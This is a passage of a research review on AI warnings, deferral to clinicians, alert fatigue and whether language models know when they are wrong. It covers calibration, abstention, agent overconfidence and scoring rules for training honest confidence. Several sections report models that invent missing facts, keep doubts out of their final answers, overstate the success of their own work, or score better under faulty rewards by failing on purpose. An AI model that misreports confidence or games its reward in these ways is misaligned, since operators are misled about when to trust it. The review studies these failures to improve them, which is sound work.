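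These figures count each patient once, but staff receive repeated alerts as the model rescores the same people. To find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. If each took five minutes, that would be 1¾ to 3 hours of work. That time may be well spent, because the model's correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

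Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the other 70% means catching only 42% of all cases. During that hour, staff need to know that the lack of an alert means only that there is no usable score yet.

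Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals reduce the burden by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, although they note that this cannot make the alerts more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that muting can make alerts less useful. The study examined 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston, using the second version of the model without adjusting it to local patients. The model produced 6 false alerts for each true one when each patient was counted once, and 24 when each prediction was counted. Its AUROC at the prediction level was 0.62, and muting alerts for eight hours lowered this to 0.53, barely better than chance. This is probably because an early false alarm suppresses a later alert that would have been right.

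### Why doctors dismiss alerts

Doctors override most prescribing alerts. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) calculated a pooled rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Experience with the software does not seem to reduce overrides. At two large medical centres described in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

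An override can be appropriate. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. So although a high override rate is good evidence that an alert is annoying, it does little to show that ignoring the alert causes harm. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed what happened to patients.

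The usual explanation for overrides is alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they receive too many alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues asked whether people grow tired of an alert over time or struggle with too many at once. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians, who each typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and their acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive.

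These are associations, and the test for decline over time covered only six reminders. If the 30% drop per additional reminder is causal, clinicians who get five reminders per visit would accept each one only 24% (0.7⁴) as often as those who get one. Staff may therefore be running out of attention for alerts rather than learning to dismiss them, in which case showing fewer at a time would help more than redesigning them. Fatigue with drug alerts was hard to detect in this study because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them to begin with.

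A more sensitive alarm can help fewer patients if frequent alerts fatigue staff. Suppose an alarm detects 60% of patients with a condition and staff act on 90% of its correct alerts. Then 54% of those patients get prompt treatment. Lowering the threshold raises detection to 80% but triples the number of alerts. If staff then act on only 60% of the correct ones, 48% of those patients get prompt treatment.

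Emergency staff may be especially quick to dismiss general alerts. In one study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. But emergency staff do respond to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these alerts overall and 72 of the 75 in emergency care. They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller and 40% when the patient did, presumably because earlier use suggested that the patient could tolerate it.

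A hospital can also make an alert almost impossible to override. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But one alert of this kind, against combining a blood thinner with a particular antibiotic, delayed urgent treatment for four patients. The Air Force's ban on Patriot units firing without permission could likewise delay urgent action.

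### Passing cases to another reader

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so there is already someone a machine can hand a case to. Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC, which applies learning to defer to medical images. It learns the AI scores at which clinicians have been right more often than the AI. To do this, it needs only the AI's outputs, the clinicians' diagnoses and the correct answers, according to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*.

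On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five AI tools tested. These results came from stored images, in settings that Google DeepMind called hypothetical, so they do not show how well radiologists would read if the easy images went to the AI and they spent the day on difficult ones.

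The threshold for relying on the AI alone determines how much disease the system misses. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019) simulated reporting mammograms with low AI scores as normal without a radiologist's review. One threshold reduced the reading by 47% but left 7% of the examinations with cancer unread. A stricter threshold reduced the reading by 17% and left 1% of the examinations with cancer unread.

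A Swedish trial called MASAI was more cautious and kept at least one radiologist on every case. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes how researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Reading workload fell by 44%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. Since single reading halves the work, about 88% of the mammograms must have gone to one radiologist.

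The saving did not lead to more false alarms or fewer detected cancers. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The full results also cover interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include ones that screening missed. Particle.news' *AI-Assisted Mammography Cuts Interval Cancers and Radiologist Workload in Swedish Trial* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, and that screening caught 81% of cancers with AI and 74% without. The detection rates imply between 70 and 90 interval cancers in each group, so a 12% difference is about ten women and could be due to chance. The difference is better evidence that the AI did no harm than that it prevented missed cancers.

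*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how researchers in Aberdeen kept the AI's opinion from the people reading the mammograms. If the AI flagged a woman's images after the readers had decided not to recall her, the images went to an extra review. Routine screening of 10,889 women found 106 cancers, and the extra reviews found 11 more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found a similar arrangement superior to ordinary double reading.

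The Aberdeen AI also refused to read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they met its exclusion criteria, and a software error kept it from receiving the images of another 4,992 women. These women lost the extra check but still had ordinary screening, because people read every image. Refusal does very little harm when the normal process continues without the AI.

However, people reading the images cannot tell when a hidden threshold has stopped working. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where the system's output did not affect care. The 9,266 live cases differed enough from the earlier test images that researchers had to reset the threshold. Someone therefore has to keep checking how many cases the system refers and how many it gets wrong.

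### Clinicians who see the AI's advice

A machine that never refuses has drawbacks too. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in an interview for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Several recent studies measured what happens when clinicians receive a definite but wrong answer.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They also tended to feel more confident when using the AI, whether or not it was right. The AI's developers plan to address this by showing the model's certainty beside each label, but the experiment did not test that display.

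Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) made the opposite mistake and trusted the AI too little. In 1,384 cases their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, but they switched in only 139. In another 569 cases they were right and the AI was wrong, and they switched in 82. The advice produced a net gain of 57 correct answers, whereas always accepting it in these cases would have gained 815 (1,384 − 569). More expressions of doubt would probably do little to help clinicians this sceptical, though they might benefit a lot from a convincing sign of when the AI is reliable.

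*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased lists greatly reduced the gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an assistant that made suggestions while the physician was questioning the patient, and found signs of over-reliance. Advice at that stage can influence which questions a physician asks, so a warning with the final diagnosis may come too late.

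Doubt can also come from the clinician. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) tested several ways of using an AI when a radiologist was uncertain. Combining the radiologist's decision with the AI's in those cases raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. This approach adds no interruptions when the radiologist is confident, but it also cannot catch errors in those cases.

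### Interrupting, labelling or referring

An interruptive alert forces a person to respond before continuing. The prescribing studies show that such alerts can change what doctors do, but Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that each one leaves less attention for the others. Interruption therefore suits a fault that is rare, serious and can be fixed immediately, such as a name on an ECG that does not match the patient's.

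A passive label stays on the screen for anyone who looks. Wong and colleagues suggest using the sepsis score this way, to put patients on a watchlist. Over a whole hospital stay, 4 to 8 flags were enough to find one case, because a flag counted as correct even if sepsis did not develop within the next 12 hours. A label takes less attention, but people can more easily overlook it or, like the dermatologists, see it and keep their own view.

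A silent referral takes up a second reader's time, but the first reader doesn't have to weigh the software's output and can't be swayed by its errors. In breast screening, readers found more cancers with this arrangement. However, these studies involved different tasks and different software, so they do not show that a referral would work better than an alert for the same patients.

### When there is no second reader

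A mammogram can wait for another radiologist, so if the screening software refers twice as many cases as expected, a queue forms and some women get their results later. Decisions about an approaching aircraft can't wait. Suppose an officer at headquarters checks doubtful radar tracks for several Patriot batteries, taking 20 seconds over each, and a battery has 60 seconds to decide. The officer can check three tracks in that time. If ten batteries each refer a track at once, seven will have spent their 60 seconds waiting for an answer that didn't come.

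People also differ in how well they can take over when an AI system refuses. A radiologist who takes over a mammogram has the same images as the AI and years of practice at reading them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information besides the computer's symbol.

Ambulance crews are somewhere in between, because a paramedic can sometimes ask a cardiologist to look at a tracing. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, who worried that AI would be unreliable and disrupt their work. The paper also cites an experiment in which stressed paramedics in a simulated cardiac emergency still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and overall performance declined. Crews under stress may therefore be more likely to follow a warning tied to a rehearsed step, such as "check name, repeat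 tracing", than one that requires fresh reasoning.

Hospital override rates are also a poor guide to how a missile crew would treat a warning about a single engagement, because a doctor may see a thousand drug alerts a year, while many crews never fire at a real target. Drug alerts are more like warnings about the state of the equipment, such as the intermittent IFF faults on the Gettysburg, because crews could see those repeatedly on every watch.

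### Finding the tolerable rate

Researchers cannot yet say how many warnings are too many, partly because they rarely define alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one. They recommend measuring a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is better than counting overrides, because a doctor can dismiss many useless alerts and still act on the ones that matter.

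A good test would randomly assign hospital units, or crews in regular simulator training, to different warning rates for several months. It would have to vary the number of warnings separately from the share that are correct, because lowering the threshold for a warning usually changes both. Both probably matter. Ancker and colleagues found fewer responses when more reminders came at once, while research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that an AI's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence. Designers should ration even true warnings if the number matters most, but if accuracy matters most, crews could tolerate frequent warnings as long as nearly all pointed to a real fault.

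As in the trial proposed earlier for confidence displays, the researchers would insert known faults, then count how many operators missed and how many sound answers they rejected. The tolerable rate of warnings is the point where more warnings stop improving operators' decisions. The hospital in the invented example had already passed that point, since tripling the alerts cut the share of patients treated promptly from 54% to 48%.

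## Do current language models know when they are wrong?

Warnings help a crew only if they fall on wrong answers more often than on right ones. A language model can do this only if something it computes differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers look for that difference in the probabilities of the words the model writes, the agreement between its answers when a question is repeated, the confidence it states when asked, as a percentage, and its internal activity.

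### Reading out a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The easiest way to measure its confidence is to combine the probabilities of the tokens it chose. But this measures confidence in a wording, which can differ from confidence in an answer. Suppose a model gives 40% to "heart attack", 35% to "myocardial infarction" and 25% to "pericarditis", an inflammation around the heart. The first two phrases mean the same thing, so the model has put 75% on one diagnosis, even though no single phrase has more than 40%.

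Asking the question several times avoids this problem. If eight of ten replies name a heart attack, in any wording, the confidence is 80%. But a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 100%. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict errors from the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes at a given layer and token. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes a common version. Researchers record the hidden state h for many questions, note whether each answer was right, and fit a weight for each number in the list. For a new question, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

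1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

To compare response times, assume a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 500 tokens for its reasoning and answer, so a reply takes 5 seconds.

| Readout | Extra time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | none | access to the probabilities |
| Stated percentage | under 0.1 seconds | a few more tokens |
| Agreement across ten replies | 45 seconds in sequence, almost none in parallel | ten times the computing |
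| Probe | under a millisecond | access to hidden states, and labelled examples |

Generating ten replies in sequence would take far too long for a missile crew. A method can also be unusable because it needs data that some models don't provide. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested only models with public weights, because closed models do not supply the word probabilities they needed.

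A probe can estimate whether a model's answer will be correct before the model starts to write it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the task's tests, with an AUROC of 0.88. Predictions from the length of the task description alone reached 0.66, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the task is.

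### Early findings, and the effect of preference training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. The model judged its answer better when they first showed it several of its own answers. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

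Developers later began training models on people's preferences between answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that this distorts the models' word probabilities. A likely reason is that learning to predict text rewards accurate probabilities. If 70% of similar passages continue one way, the model scores best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. Preference training instead rewards answers that people like, so it can push the probability of the model's top answer towards 100% whether or not that answer is right. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found a preference-trained model clearly overconfident at medium and high confidence. The usual correction, which softens all the probabilities by the same factor, only partly fixed this.

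The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also cites work in which the confidence percentages that models stated had almost no relation to accuracy, but that finding no longer holds everywhere. Li and colleagues had five recent models answer hard research questions by searching the web. The percentage stated with the final answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. This was better than word probabilities and usually better than agreement across eight attempts, which takes eight times as much computation.

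### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering, which models must answer from memory. What it calls the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

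A model can lower its rate by withholding answers instead of guessing, but it may then give fewer right answers. System B, the hypothetical ECG reader, gets 70 tracings right and 30 wrong if it answers everything, a rate of 100%. If it withholds the 50 answers it is less confident about, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and its rate drops to 5/55, or 9%, even though it has the same information about its own errors.

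Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Combining these published figures gives approximate results per 100 questions. The last column subtracts nine points for each wrong answer, which suits an operator who needs to be 90% confident before acting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Net score | Right minus 9 × wrong |
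|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | about 30 |

Argon goes from last place to first when errors are penalized more heavily, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 do worse than a system that never answers. The models might have withheld more answers if they had known how heavily errors would count, so the last column shows how they behaved on this test, not the best they could do.

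A model can decline more questions without getting fewer right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Declining often is also enough by itself to give a model a low hallucination rate. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has one of the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis's list, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

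Developers can reduce guessing quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. A stricter threshold for answering would have lowered accuracy on its own, so something else must also have improved, but that may be the model's knowledge of facts rather than of its own errors.

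### Questions that cannot be answered

An operator, unlike a factual quiz, may ask a question that can't be answered because a fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but hardly ever abstained when they should have on a set of medical questions. Making a model larger had almost no effect.

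Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, or declining to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues found that correct abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. It fell even on math problems that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting the facts before the final question. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve abstention on one set of problems and worsened it on another. The models often invented the missing facts. They also expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards definite, confident answers.

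Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones show the same tendency. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning models still tended to do worse at abstaining, and reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Artificial Analysis also reports a higher guessing rate for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort (11%) than at medium effort (4%). Training may be able to reverse the effect, since *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example can change when a reasoning model abstains.

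Researchers disagree about whether models contain information about their limits that they fail to report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question with "Mostly Not". Both could be right, because detecting that a problem lacks a necessary fact may be easier than detecting that a finished answer is wrong.

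### Unfamiliar conditions and missing inputs

Distribution shift harms calibration more than it harms a model's ability to rank its answers. Earlier research summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that calibration deteriorates even where accuracy partly holds up. Because the ranking usually survives, as few as 50 labelled examples from the new conditions can restore most of the calibration, according to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*.

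Fifty examples may be easy to collect when a hospital adopts new ECG machines, but they don't help when conditions changed ten minutes ago and nobody yet knows which answers were right. They also leave considerable doubt about how accurate answers are at any one confidence level. If 40 of 50 answers given at the same level are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

Some confidence estimates stay more accurate than others when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set up its estimates on one kind of question and tested them on another. When the language changed, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 for an agreement-based method and 0.14 for word probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give a confidence estimate before reasoning and another after. This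 improved calibration on two unfamiliar sets of questions, but clear errors remained.

Probes take little compute to run but often fail on a new type of task. A linear probe looks for one direction in the space of hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* found that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, so a probe trained on one task is almost useless on another. More flexible probes do better. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), non-linear probes trained on one set of factual questions outperformed conventional ones in five of six tests on other sets. However, an emergency differs from a set of factual questions much more than those sets differ from each other.

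When an input is missing, models often carry on as if they had it, as in the experiments where they described images they had never received. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a related weakness when it tested six leading models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to an object that was not there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. An assistant with this weakness would be dangerous in a combat information centre, where sailors may give the wrong aircraft's track number, as they repeatedly did in the Navy's simulator.

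### Long tasks

AI agents carry out tasks, such as searching the web or changing a program, over many steps. An agent can be well calibrated about each step and still mislead its operator about the whole task's chance of success. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each independently has a 98% chance of success, the task succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98^20). Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, add that tools introduce further uncertainty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

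Current agents are bad at estimating whether they will get a task right until they have nearly finished it. In the web-search experiments of Li and colleagues, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a task, or above 0.70 when 90% of it was complete. Combining several measures did not help. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, 8.5 times per task on the hardest-to-search set, so their early confidence was about a search they later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, but an operator with a deadline may not have time for a second attempt.

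Coding agents did much worse, even when judging finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had each model review its finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
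| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. The agents' confidence usually fell while they were working, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

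The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the large gap in AUROC, 0.85 versus about 0.55, probably also reflects what the agents could check. A web-search agent can open a page to confirm its answer, whereas the coding reviewers could read the program but not run it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that agents were overconfident on average and that giving them better information improved their calibration. An AI system that can test its conclusion against a live instrument may therefore be much better at recognizing its own errors than one that can only reread its reasoning.

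### When the user wants an answer

An operator in a hurry may tell a model to stop hedging and decide. There is little direct evidence about how such pressure affects models, but the wording of a request does change how they respond. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by adding an instruction that described when not to answer. Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the work was correct, which lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but roughly doubled the cost.

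For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instruction lowered stated confidence by almost the same amount whether the work was right or wrong, so the drop added no information about the error. Telling a model "I need an answer now" might similarly raise its stated confidence, and an operator could mistake the increase for new evidence.

### What follows for the four positions

Graded confidence is best supported when the model has finished its answer, could check it, and is working on a kind of case for which developers have recently compared confidence with results. Outside those conditions, a percentage may still help to rank cases, such as which patient's tracing a cardiologist should see first. But an operator who has to compare a single figure with an action threshold needs calibration, the property most likely to have failed.

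Argon's results show that a leading model can abstain, but it then gives no complete answer to about half the questions. A paramedic who would act on suggestions at 20% confidence or higher would lose many useful ones that way. A drop in confidence midway through a task is a poor reason for an agent to hand it over, because this would interrupt tasks that were going well about as often as tasks that were failing.

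Evidence displays could show the doubts that appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues counted these doubts as abstentions, models were also counted as abstaining on more questions they could have answered, particularly models trained to criticise themselves at length. The equipment is still a better source than the model for plain facts, such as whether an image arrived.

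The failures under unfamiliar conditions are a reason to set limits in advance, since these do not depend on the model recognising that conditions have changed. But such limits do not distinguish between cases inside the operating envelope, where a model's confidence is most useful for telling good answers from bad ones. A system could use the model's confidence inside the envelope and ignore it outside, provided that something other than the model detects when conditions move outside the envelope.

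### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could test a model's self-knowledge in unfamiliar conditions by giving it matched versions of the same cases. One version would be normal, and the others would have a missing input, a corrupted input or a setting absent from the developers' tests. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60% while average confidence fell only from 90% to 85%, confidence would have dropped a sixth as much as accuracy. Researchers should report calibration and AUROC separately for each version.

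Evaluations should also compare models that answer the same share of cases, so that a cautious model does not seem better at recognizing its errors just because it answers less. They should include a simple predictor based on question difficulty as a baseline, as prompt length was for the code probe. For agents, they should record confidence at fixed times, since an operator needs to know at 30 seconds whether the answer due at 60 seconds will be reliable. Repeating every case with a neutral request and an urgent one would measure the effect of pressure.

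The most useful figure for an operator is the error rate among answers whose confidence is above the threshold for acting on them. If researchers check only 30 such answers and find no errors, the true rate could still be almost 10%. They would need about 300 independent answers without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. They would need another 300 for each unfamiliar condition.

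## Can truthful self-assessment be trained?

Developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly, but only if honesty earns a better score than bluffing. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so honesty earns no more than bluffing.

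### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of finished models have this flaw. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who picks the version with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

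They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, where t is the confidence the user requires. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t

p > t.

For the weapon in the earlier example, t is 0.9 and the penalty is 9, which is the ratio of harms used to set the action threshold. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model does better to withhold it. An answer with a 95% chance scores an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so the model should give it.

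Telling a model the stakes is not enough to make it decline when it should. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,326 factual questions and told them how much credit they would get for declining. The models declined more often as the credit rose. But on the scales equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

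One remedy is to apply the penalty during training as well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They drew a random threshold for each question, stated it in the prompt and scored the answer accordingly. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

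### Rewarding an honest percentage

Training works better when the model states a confidence, q, with each answer and the score depends on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared gap between q and that outcome. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

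p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (p − q)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is correct, p, which makes squared error a proper scoring rule. An honest report has an expected reward of p², so the model also gets a higher reward for more accurate answers. If an answer is 70% likely to be correct, the expected reward is 0.49 for reporting 70% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. If the answer is only 40% likely to be correct, an honest report gets 0.16.

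Wu and colleagues show that this reward also measures how useful the model's percentage, q, would be on average to operators with different thresholds. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each operator uses the answer only if q is above their own threshold, t. Using a right answer scores 1, using a wrong one scores −1, and setting the answer aside scores 2t − 1, so using it is worthwhile exactly when its chance of being right is above t. If q is 70%, the average score across operators is 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91 for a right answer and −0.7 + 0.21 = −0.49 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues' formula gives the same two numbers. Training the model therefore doesn't require anyone's threshold. The model can give a percentage and leave each operator to decide whether it is high enough, as advocates of graded confidence want.

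Some other proper scoring rules fail when combined with a reward for accuracy. The logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. At p = 0.3, an honest report earns

0.3 × (1 + ln 0.3) + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31.

Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that deliberately gives an answer certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence in it scores ln 1 = 0, which means no penalty. The model is then perfectly calibrated but useless. Because the penalty has no upper limit, a larger bonus for right answers only moves the problem to answers that are less likely to be right.

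Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculated that a model can expect a better logarithmic score by failing deliberately whenever p, its chance of being correct, is below about 65%. Doubling the squared-error penalty creates the same incentive below 50%. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions from which they had removed some of the sources. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21% with ordinary training, 2% with the logarithmic score and 10% with the doubled penalty. Some of the answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Without the doubling, the squared-error penalty kept accuracy at 20%.

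Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but lowered it by only a few percentage points on another. A developer who tested only on the second set might not notice the mistake.

Developers can choose among sound rewards to influence whether a model is more likely to be overconfident or underconfident. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that punish overconfidence more and others that punish underconfidence more, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. A system that is underconfident when it labels something a missile would suit the crew of a returning Tornado better than a ship under attack.

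### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, which were mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs in equal shares of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They compared their reward with ordinary training plus either a second model trained to predict errors or a probe of the first model's hidden state. In the table, the gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

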